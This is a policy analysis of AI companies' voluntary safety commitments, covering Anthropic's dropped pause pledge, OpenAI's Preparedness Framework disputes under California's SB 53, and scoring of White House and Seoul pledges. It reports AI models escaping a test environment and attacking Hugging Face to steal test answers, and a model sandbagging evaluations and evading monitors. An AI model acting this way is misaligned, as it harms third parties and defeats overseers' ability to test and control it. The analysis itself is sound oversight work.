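4. This hasn't happened yet, but it is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic concludes that it should commit to what it can achieve alone and press for stricter rules that bind everyone, rather than promise to meet an absolute safety standard regardless of what others do.

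The first two premises are hard to dispute, but a company's own contribution still matters because a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe. A pause therefore has a direct benefit, and the argument holds only if the harm from pausing is greater.

The disagreement is mostly about whether a pause by one company would make the world less safe. That depends on how much competitors would also slow down, and on whether useful safety research requires the newest models. Anthropic's chief executive concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If he is right, a pause by the leading company would take some pressure off the others, and the harm would be smaller than Anthropic predicts.

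Every developer can also use this argument. If each one believes that its competitors are less careful, none of them will pause, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. The conditional promises in Appendix A are an attempt to avoid this outcome, and are in effect an offer to be careful if others are. But Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions hold, and competitors can't rely on the offer if they can't predict when Anthropic will consider it accepted.

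The fourth premise supports an exception better than it supports removing the rule. Anthropic could have kept the commitment to pause and exempted itself only after a competitor had crossed a threshold without safeguards. In earlier versions, Anthropic had already warned that it might relax its requirements in roughly that situation, so the commitment was never unconditional. This makes it less clear why Anthropic needed to drop the general commitment before the situation arose. Its best answer is probably that it no longer expected to keep the promise, and that saying so early was more honest.

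### What the critics say

A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and say it "has quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center pointed to the February removal of the unilateral pause commitments. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

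The signatories include Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on contract theory, and the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. They also include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible and are unlikely to welcome a pause. So although the signatories agree that Anthropic's branding is misleading, they may not agree on what Anthropic should have promised.

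It is fair to say that Anthropic weakened the pause commitment, but not that it did so quietly, because Anthropic (2026) announced the new version on the day it took effect and published its reasons. "Quietly" would better suit the November finding on automated research, which Zinner saw in the filing but not in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the change broke promises "that many people relied upon when making important decisions". The collective-action argument doesn't answer this, since someone who joined Anthropic because of the old policy has lost something even if the new one is better for the world.

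In his 30 November essay, Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states might develop it first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. He does want the industry to slow down, and he proposes legislation that includes "speed limits" on self-improvement.

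According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he also lists voluntary steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time" and has held back a new model for six weeks. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that Anthropic is reckless, but a weaker one to people who no longer trust its promises. Until Anthropic formalises the new steps, it can withdraw them as easily as the old pause.

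### OpenAI's limits on deployment

OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 as a beta version and called it "a living document". Under that version, OpenAI would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. OpenAI replaced that limit in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

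The change was smaller than it sounds. Under the beta version, OpenAI could already release a dangerous model once safeguards had brought its rating down to medium. OpenAI replaced that fixed rating with the "sufficiently minimize" test, which it applies to its own safeguards.

Version 2 also added a clause about competitors. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune took this to mean that OpenAI might release even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. But to use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

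Outsiders could easily check for the public acknowledgement, and having to make it might embarrass OpenAI enough to discourage casual use of the clause. The other conditions are weaker. If the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can be "more protective" with very few. Once a dangerous system is available, OpenAI can also argue that a second one adds little risk, and a third company could then make the same argument by pointing to OpenAI's system. A fixed minimum level of safeguards would prevent this.

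Anthropic's second promise in Appendix A requires it to raise its standards to match careful competitors, while OpenAI's clause lets it lower its standards in response to a careless one. But OpenAI kept a general rule and added an exception, roughly as Anthropic could have done with its pause.

OpenAI may soon change the clause. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. When OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

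### If the promise were in a contract

In contract law, a promise is illusory if it leaves performance entirely up to the person making it, as in "I will pay you $100 if I feel like it". A court won't enforce such a promise because the speaker hasn't given up any freedom.

Courts often uphold a promise that looks illusory by requiring the promisor to use its discretion in good faith. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer had agreed to buy land for a shopping centre if his broker obtained leases that were "satisfactory" to the developer. The seller backed out and argued that the developer had promised nothing, since he could always claim to be dissatisfied. The California Supreme Court disagreed because the developer had to judge the leases honestly and so couldn't withdraw at will.

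Suppose an insurer paid Anthropic for the first promise in Appendix A, and Anthropic was delaying a model while it was clearly ahead. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic is the judge of that, but it can't end the duty just by choosing to, so a court would probably enforce the promise, as the court did in *Mattei*. If internal emails showed that executives still thought they were a year ahead when they declared the lead gone, the insurer would have a strong case. If they had honestly overestimated a competitor, Anthropic would probably win, unless the court also required the belief to be reasonable. Courts tend to require this for questions of ordinary commercial quality or fitness, and less often for questions that call for complex judgement.

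If the contract also included the policy's amendment clause, which requires neither outside consent nor advance notice, the board could delete the promise and release the model the same day. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause in a video rental company's online terms because the company could change the terms at any time, even for disputes that had already arisen. The insurer's promise would be vulnerable for the same reason. The duty of good faith might not save it, since courts are reluctant to use that duty to cancel a right that the contract expressly grants.

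A 30-day notice period for amendments would probably make the promise enforceable, because Anthropic would then be bound for at least 30 days. The power to amend is therefore a bigger problem than the reference to Anthropic's belief, although the reference to belief looks worse.

No insurer has paid for Appendix A, and company policies usually lack the consideration that a contract needs. A reasonable reader also wouldn't take such a policy as an offer, especially when Anthropic calls it "voluntary" and "a living document". Without a contract, there is normally no contractual duty of good faith, so a court wouldn't ask whether Anthropic judged its lead honestly.

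The people Mowshowitz describes could argue that they reasonably relied on the old pause commitment. An employee who turned down another job because of it would have one of the better claims, but would still have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on a text that Anthropic had reserved the right to rewrite. Employees may have a stronger claim under the promise of protection from retaliation for reporting breaches. That promise is specific and addressed to them, and courts in some American states enforce definite promises in staff handbooks.

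### When flexibility is justified

Anthropic's first year with the policy shows why a company might want some flexibility. On its policy page, Anthropic lists several ways it fell short of version 1.0. It finished one round of evaluations three days late and used the extra time to improve the tests. The policy also called for a sixfold safety margin, which can't protect anyone if nobody can measure it. In one domain, Anthropic's evaluations weren't designed to establish that margin because its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence.

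Anthropic responded in version 2.0 by loosening the rules on testing while keeping the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. This flexibility is fairly easy to defend, since testing methods become outdated quickly and staff can replace them with better ones. Still, doubling the testing interval to six months was a large concession for a three-day delay. Flexibility about whether to hold back a dangerous model needs a much stronger justification, because the company has the most to gain from it when the danger is greatest.

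Procedural safeguards can partly make up for a flexible promise. Anthropic's most useful one applies when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks. In that case, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't approve the Risk Report alone, and both the board and the Trust must explicitly agree. This gives the financially disinterested trustees a veto where commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. But the board only has to consult the trustees before changing the policy, so it could remove this safeguard without their consent. Requiring the Trust's consent to any change that weakens the policy would prevent this.

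Advance notice is the main thing missing. A company should be able to tighten its policy immediately, but it could wait 30 days before a weaker version took effect and keep applying the old version to any model that had already crossed a threshold. Employees, customers and regulators would then have time to object while the old promise was still in force.

Published reasons for a change are most useful if the company also explains what the old text would have required of its current models. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or avoiding an expensive duty that is about to apply.

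A change log helps only if it describes the important changes. Anthropic's page links to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0. In the policy's own log, Anthropic describes that version only as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been hard to read, but Anthropic doesn't mention the pause commitment in the log entry, so a reader who wants to see exactly what was removed has to compare versions 2.2 and 3.0.

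## Settling disputes over ambiguous wording

Two honest people can read the same sentence in a safety framework and disagree about what it requires. Courts regularly face this problem with statutes and contracts, and they have developed conventional rules, called canons of interpretation, for settling what a legal text means. SB 53 now requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so a judge may have to apply similar rules to an AI company's framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026 and again in September, and both disputes are largely about wording.

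### The canons and their limits

Canons are presumptions, and a good enough argument can overcome any of them. In 1950 the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn listed 28 canons and matched each with a counter-canon that a lawyer could cite for the opposite result. Canons are still useful for seeing which side needs the more strained argument.

Under the plain meaning canon, a court starts with the ordinary sense of the words and stops there if they settle the question. OpenAI's definition of Critical cybersecurity capability is a good example. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading the models had reached Critical, but he wondered whether the flaws they exploited satisfied the phrase "of all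 severity levels" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). That phrase appears in only one of the definition's two tests, and meeting either is enough because OpenAI joined them with "OR". The other test is whether a model can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-protected targets when given only a broad goal, so the phrase may not matter.

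Appealing to plain meaning often doesn't settle a dispute, because each side thinks its own reading is the plain one. California courts are also fairly willing to consider evidence from outside the contract about what it means. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. G. W. Thomas Drayage* (1968), the state's Supreme Court allowed such evidence whenever the wording could reasonably have the meaning claimed.

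A court also reads the text as a whole, including its headings, definitions and cross-references. This works less well for a long document with many authors, who may not have noticed inconsistencies between sections.

Under a related canon, courts presume that the drafter meant every word to have an effect, so they avoid readings that make a phrase redundant. But people do repeat themselves, especially in a document like a safety framework, which is written partly to explain.

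If a specific provision conflicts with a general one, the specific one prevails. This rule applies only when the two provisions really conflict, and both sides can often claim that the provision they rely on is the more specific one.

Listing one thing can exclude others. If a company lists three grounds for delaying a release, a court may infer that a fourth ground doesn't count. The inference fails if the company wrote "including but not limited to", or if the drafter probably never thought of the missing item.

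A court can also prefer the interpretation that better serves the text's purpose, but most texts have more than one. OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework both to prevent severe harm and to let it deploy very capable systems, and a reader who mentions only one of these aims can justify almost any interpretation.

Finally, under the rule of *contra proferentem*, a court reads ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it. California's Civil Code applies the rule to contracts only when the other rules haven't removed the uncertainty. A typical case is an insurance policy, where the insurer chose the words and could have made them clearer, while the customer could only sign or walk away.

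### Why ambiguity may help the company

When the state asks a court to penalise a company under SB 53, two principles support resolving ambiguities in the company's safety framework in its favour. *Contra proferentem* would resolve them against the company, which wrote every word, but it is a rule for contracts.

Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the US Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for moving a stolen aeroplane across state lines because the law covered a "motor vehicle", which most people would take to mean something that runs on land. The constitutional principle of fair notice bars the government from punishing people, including with civil penalties, under a rule they had no reasonable way to understand. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court set aside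 a regulator's orders against broadcasters because the regulator hadn't warned them that brief swearing or nudity could break its indecency rules.

SB 53's penalties are civil, so lenity doesn't apply automatically. California courts have also tended to give a broad reading to civil statutes that protect the public, as the state's Supreme Court did in *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), a case about lead leaching from taps. That tendency helps the Attorney General in disputes over what the Act means, but less in disputes over what a company's own framework means.

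The case for fair notice is also weaker here than in *McBoyle*, because OpenAI wrote its framework and can amend it at any time, while McBoyle couldn't rewrite the statute. If ambiguity always protected the drafter, companies would have a reason to write ambiguously. But the usual justification for *contra proferentem*, protecting customers who sign forms they can't negotiate, doesn't fit well either, because the Attorney General isn't such a customer. A court might apply neither rule and choose the better reading. It could then treat an honest misunderstanding as a reason for a small penalty, since the amount depends on severity.

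Penalty cases reverse the usual incentives. A customer in a contract dispute gains by showing that the insurer's wording is ambiguous, but in a penalty case the company gains from ambiguity, so its critics are better off arguing that the text is clear. In the first dispute, the company argued that the text was ambiguous and its critics argued that it was clear.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the company's first launch with High cybersecurity capability, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached High, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

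The Preparedness Framework has a table with a row for High cybersecurity capability. One column describes the risks, and the next lists the safeguards. The risk column has two paragraphs:

- The first is about people using the model to automate and scale up cyberattacks.
- The second is about the model itself. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can get around sandboxing (confinement to an isolated environment) or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk.

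The safeguard column has four entries. The disputed one is "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which applies when OpenAI uses a model internally on a large scale.

The Midas Project interprets this entry as triggered by a High rating, whatever the model's autonomy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group points out that OpenAI's own system card referred to activating safeguards.

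OpenAI reads the entry as applying only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which the framework defines as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its existing wording was ambiguous and could suggest that safeguards were necessary regardless of autonomy. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

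The choice of reading matters because, if the duty applied, OpenAI probably hadn't met it. In the same system card, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use was asynchronous, so it didn't stop harmful actions as they happened, and that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment.

| Canon | Side it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plain meaning | Midas Project | The entry begins with "Require" and doesn't mention autonomy |
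| Text as a whole | Neither clearly | The safeguards are "risk-specific", but OpenAI treats lack of autonomy elsewhere as a way to meet the duty |
| Every word has effect | Midas Project, on balance | On OpenAI's reading, the entry largely duplicates another rule |
| Specific over general | Midas Project, weakly | The entry is the most specific rule on safeguards, but it may not conflict with anything |
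| Listing excludes others | Midas Project | The entry has one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and no second one |
| Purpose | Neither clearly | The safeguards matter most for autonomous models, but OpenAI can't yet measure autonomy well |
| Against the drafter | Midas Project | OpenAI wrote the text, though the rule may not apply |
| Lenity and fair notice | OpenAI | They help only if real doubt remains |

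OpenAI's best argument is based on the layout of the row. The column heading is "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should address a risk in the column beside it. "Guidelines" also sounds less binding than "rules". Safeguards against misuse address the risk in the first paragraph, and safeguards against misalignment address the risk in the second. OpenAI describes the second risk only in conjunction with autonomy, so if a model can't act on its own for long, the misalignment safeguards have no risk to address. The framework's procedure for choosing safeguards supports this reading, because it starts by identifying how the associated risk could arise in a particular deployment.

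Two other passages count against OpenAI. In a separate table on long-range autonomy, it plans to require a "misalignment" safeguards report for models with High or Critical capability in any tracked category. If a model with both autonomy and High cyber capability already needs that report, the entry in the cyber row adds little unless it also covers models without autonomy. (The two aren't quite identical, since one calls for a report and the other for safeguards.)

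The other passage lists claims OpenAI could make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". This fits the Midas Project's reading well. A High rating would trigger the duty, and OpenAI could then meet it by making a documented case that the model isn't autonomous enough to be dangerous. On OpenAI's reading, that lack of autonomy would mean it never had to make the case. OpenAI could answer that the list also serves the other risk categories.

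The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, but OpenAI's isn't absurd. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, went further and wrote that the wording "doesn’t look ambiguous to me", as Nolan reported. If a court agreed with him, lenity would not apply. OpenAI's admission that the wording is ambiguous makes such a ruling a little less likely, but also makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that the Midas Project's reading is unreasonable.

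OpenAI could still lose the dispute under its own reading if GPT-5.3-Codex did have long-range autonomy. The company told Nolan that the model hadn't demonstrated this ability in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this ability, since an earlier and weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also reports that US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. This is some evidence of long-range autonomy, but the framework's definition requires more, including successful social engineering (tricking people into helping) where an attack needs it.

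OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to cyber and autonomy. It treated the model as High on cyber because it couldn't rule High out, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber, the safeguards would have applied on either reading.

### Whether a system card can clarify a framework

OpenAI published its clarification on the day it released the model, about ten months after it published the framework. Such a note could be evidence of what the framework already meant, or it could be a change to the framework.

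OpenAI's note has some value as evidence, but it is weak. Courts give weight to how the parties to a contract behaved before a dispute, because people tend to act on what they think they agreed to. The note did come before the Midas Project's public complaint, but OpenAI wrote it alone, when the narrower reading was most useful to it. Courts are similarly wary when a legislature explains years later what an earlier law meant.

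Government agencies are a closer comparison, since they also write rules and then interpret them. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the US Supreme Court refused to defer to an agency's new reading of its own regulations, partly because that reading would have made a company liable for years of past conduct without warning. The unfairness is different when an AI company reinterprets its own commitment, because the new reading would excuse the company instead of making it liable. But in both cases the rule's writer announces a convenient meaning late, so a court has little reason to defer to it.

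Documents from early 2025 would be much better evidence. OpenAI's position would be considerably stronger if its drafts or internal plans showed that staff understood the entry to require autonomy when they wrote it. If they instead showed staff preparing misalignment safeguards for any model with High cyber capability, the Midas Project's case would be almost impossible to rebut. The Attorney General, unlike outsiders, can demand such documents.

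If the note was a change, OpenAI could have made it more simply by amending the framework itself. Adding the words "if the model also has long-range autonomy" even the day before the release would have made its position much easier to defend. Because OpenAI left the framework as it was, anyone who read only that document would still have understood it in a way OpenAI considered mistaken.

A company should clarify ambiguous wording in the framework itself, date the clarification, and apply it only from that date. A system card is useful for explaining how the company applied a rule to one model, but it is a poor place to settle what the rule means.

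### What happened to the complaint

In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The office has announced no finding about GPT-5.3-Codex since then, so the Midas Project's claim remains an allegation.

Johnston raised the dispute again in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. The models involved had reportedly operated independently for days, and he told Nolan that they clearly had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now". This was a good point about OpenAI's policy, because the "in conjunction with" reading was no longer much of an excuse. The argument was weaker under SB 53 because the Governance Framework, which was the binding document by then, has no equivalent of the disputed entry.

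OpenAI doesn't seem to have made the promised correction by early September, when it still linked to the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. But it kept to its reading of the framework, writing in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the framework requires safeguards for internal use given Astra's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously". The autonomy condition made no difference for Astra, because OpenAI had rated the model Critical, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

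### The missing risk tiers

In its Governance Framework, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. On 14 September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The group's main concern was loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess as a separate category.

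According to Forlini's article, the framework commits OpenAI to assigning every new model a tier from one to three in each of four categories, with different mitigations for each tier. The text is weaker than that, since harmful manipulation has no tiers and no tier comes with specific mitigations. The allegation has to rest on these passages:

- OpenAI estimates systemic risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable".
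- When it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category".
- For cyber offence, "We use these measurable thresholds for decision-making".
- It documents the results of its assessments in a model report, and it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting at launch.

These raise two separate questions, whether OpenAI has to use the tiers and whether it has to publish them.

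The Midas Project has a fairly good case that OpenAI must use the tiers. "Where appropriate and practicable" lets OpenAI skip a tier sometimes, but if it could ignore the tiers in every release, the other two statements about using them would have no effect. The sentence on cyber offence is also more specific than the general qualification and has no exception. However, a system card that doesn't list a tier doesn't prove that OpenAI failed to use the tiers. It may have assigned them internally and recorded them in an unpublished model report.

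The plain meaning of the framework favours OpenAI on whether it had to publish the tier. OpenAI promised "details" without stating that they would include a tier. The Midas Project could reply that the tier is the main result of the assessment, and that a hospital that promised patients details of their tests would be expected to tell them the diagnosis. That is a reasonable complaint about transparency, but a court would have to add wording to the framework to make publishing the tier a duty.

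### The separate duty to publish a summary

SB 53 gives the Midas Project a better argument. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducted under its framework and their results, whatever the framework says about publication. If OpenAI assessed Astra under the Governance Framework, it had to publish a summary of the results. If it didn't assess Astra, it broke its promise to do so.

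OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It added that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, while the Governance Framework explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. This implies that OpenAI can resolve the dilemma by running one set of tests, using the results under both frameworks and summarising them in a system card. The Act does not require it to test everything twice or to use a particular label.

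The wording of the two frameworks supports OpenAI here. Tier 3 for cyber offence is almost word for word the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical, and Tier 2 closely follows its definition of High. The same is true of the upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons. So when OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, it in effect told readers that the model was at Tier 3. Omitting a label that any careful reader could supply would be at most a very technical violation.

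This answer doesn't work as well for loss of control, because there is no Preparedness rating to translate. The closest category, AI self-improvement, covers only part of the risk. OpenAI can still point to much relevant material in the GPT-6 Astra system card, which has an alignment section and reports several unflattering results. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes evade the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, though better aligned overall.

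Those findings resemble Tier 2 for loss of control, which describes a model that can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", although they are worded as "sometimes" rather than "reliably". OpenAI doesn't say which tier it thinks Astra has reached, so readers get much of the evidence without the conclusion. Whether that is enough depends on what the Act means by a summary of results. OpenAI could argue that "results" means the test results, and that its loss-of-control tiers are mostly "exploratory". The Attorney General could argue that an assessment of risk ends in a judgement about how large the risk is, so a summary that omits the judgement is incomplete.

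The Act's purpose favours the Attorney General, since the legislature wanted the public to be able to compare what companies promise with what they do. But the Act doesn't define a summary or mention tiers, so fair notice favours OpenAI. Overall, the claim that OpenAI broke the law merely by leaving out the tiers looks weak. The claim that it published too little about loss of control is more serious and has to be checked separately for each of the three releases.

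OpenAI could settle most of this dispute by adding a short table to each system card that gives the tier in each category or explains why a tier wasn't appropriate or practicable. It hadn't done so for Astra by 29 September. The system card's change log has four entries from the two weeks after the allegation, none of which adds a tier.

The California Attorney General hasn't publicly taken a side on the tiers either. At the end of September, his office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of its investigation into the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The office also said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

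On 16 November the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". But the complaint opens with the Hugging Face attack, and its front page cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. California's unfair competition law also covers practices that break other statutes, so SB 53 could still come into the case. Johnson's (2026) account of the suit, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, mentions neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor the tiers. The suit's allegations are unproven.

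## Checking voluntary promises against what companies did

No court will decide whether a company has kept a voluntary pledge, so outsiders have to judge from public evidence. (A company may still be liable for falsely claiming to have kept its pledge.) Most pledges are too vague to judge straight away, so it helps to break the text into yes-or-no questions, fix a date, and look for evidence on each question.

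### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored companies' conduct against their promises. They covered the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The companies had promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They had also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems.

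The July 2023 pledge is harder to check than it looks because it covered only models beyond "the current industry frontier" (then GPT-4, Claude 2 and others). If that frontier is fixed at July 2023, the pledge covers almost every leading model released since. If it moves as new models are released, the pledge never applies to a company whose models are always second best. In September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which also covers companies that trail the leaders. Wang and her colleagues scored each company on its flagship model.

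The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the White House's own wording, and decided what evidence would earn a "yes" on each. For "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. They counted only what companies had disclosed themselves by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, recording a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 yes-or-no scores, or 76%, and settled the rest by discussion.

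OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The average was 52% in the published conference abstract, though other versions of the paper give 53% or 54%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

### "Not done" and "not disclosed"

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they couldn't find enough public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still protect its weights. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security to potential thieves. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

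Asking a company sometimes establishes whether it did what it promised. The White House text listed self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself, among the things to test for. A year after the first companies signed, Meta confirmed that it didn't specifically test for this, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Meta added that it did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. Without that answer, an outsider could have said only that Meta hadn't disclosed a self-replication test.

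It is therefore better to record four possible results than two:

| Result | Example from the White House commitments |
|---|---|
| Done | OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving a US government institute access to their models |
| Not done | Meta confirmed in 2024 that it didn't specifically test for self-replication |
| Not disclosed | Eleven companies published too little about how they protect model weights |
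| Not applicable | Several companies had no audio or image models to watermark |

The last row matters because Wang and her colleagues counted "not applicable" as a "yes". This helped raise the average for watermarking to 92%. Among the eight companies that do make audio or image models, the average was 84%, still higher than for any other commitment.

Assessors can also be generous when they mark a commitment as met. Transformer reported that OpenAI's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, excluded problems with its models. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's schemes technically met the commitment but left out jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Wang and her colleagues nevertheless gave OpenAI full marks on bug bounties for the end of 2024. Either OpenAI had broadened its scheme by then or the two assessments used different standards. Wang's team also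 gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other companies about 40%. But the members include most of the biggest developers, which might have published more anyway. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but companies also publish this information to sell their models. The researchers recommend that companies publish a progress report six months after making a pledge, partly to show what they changed because of it.

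Anyone repeating the exercise today would also have to check whether the pledge still applies. The companies intended to follow it until regulations covering the same issues came into force. SB 53 now covers some of those issues, but it is unclear whether one state's law is enough to end the pledge.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to a more demanding pledge at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay below them. If they couldn't keep risks below the thresholds, they promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to publish a safety framework covering these commitments by the next summit, which France hosted in February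 2025.

The publication promise is the easiest to check. METR (2025) counted twelve companies with a published policy by March 2025. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories, although xAI had published only a draft. In February, the Midas Project (2025) found that ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil every component of the pledge, and it gave none of them a grade above B-. Meta was among these ten, although it is also on METR's list. The two results are compatible, because METR counted documents and the Midas Project checked whether they contained everything the companies had promised.

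The deadline seems to have made a difference. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks and found that more than half of the frameworks dated from 2025. METR had already counted twelve by March, so a good number must have appeared within weeks of the deadline. That timing is hard to explain without the pledge. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the White House scores, but only on whether companies published a framework, not on how good it was.

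Four more companies later joined, bringing the total to twenty signatories. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that still had no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for on-device AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counted eight of the twenty as having broken the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

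The more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, covers fewer companies. It assessed nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had signed the pledge but still hadn't published a framework almost sixteen months after the deadline. They could argue that the pledge covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones and that they had none, but it would then be unclear what they meant by signing.

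Trackers also make mistakes, or at least disagree. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed Z.ai's framework as published, while METR listed no framework for the company. The institute also rated xAI's framework "substantially implemented", based on xAI's own survey response. In 2026, xAI didn't return the survey, and its rating fell to "in progress". Meta did return it, and its rating rose from unclear to "substantially implemented". A company's implementation rating may therefore depend partly on whether it returns the survey.

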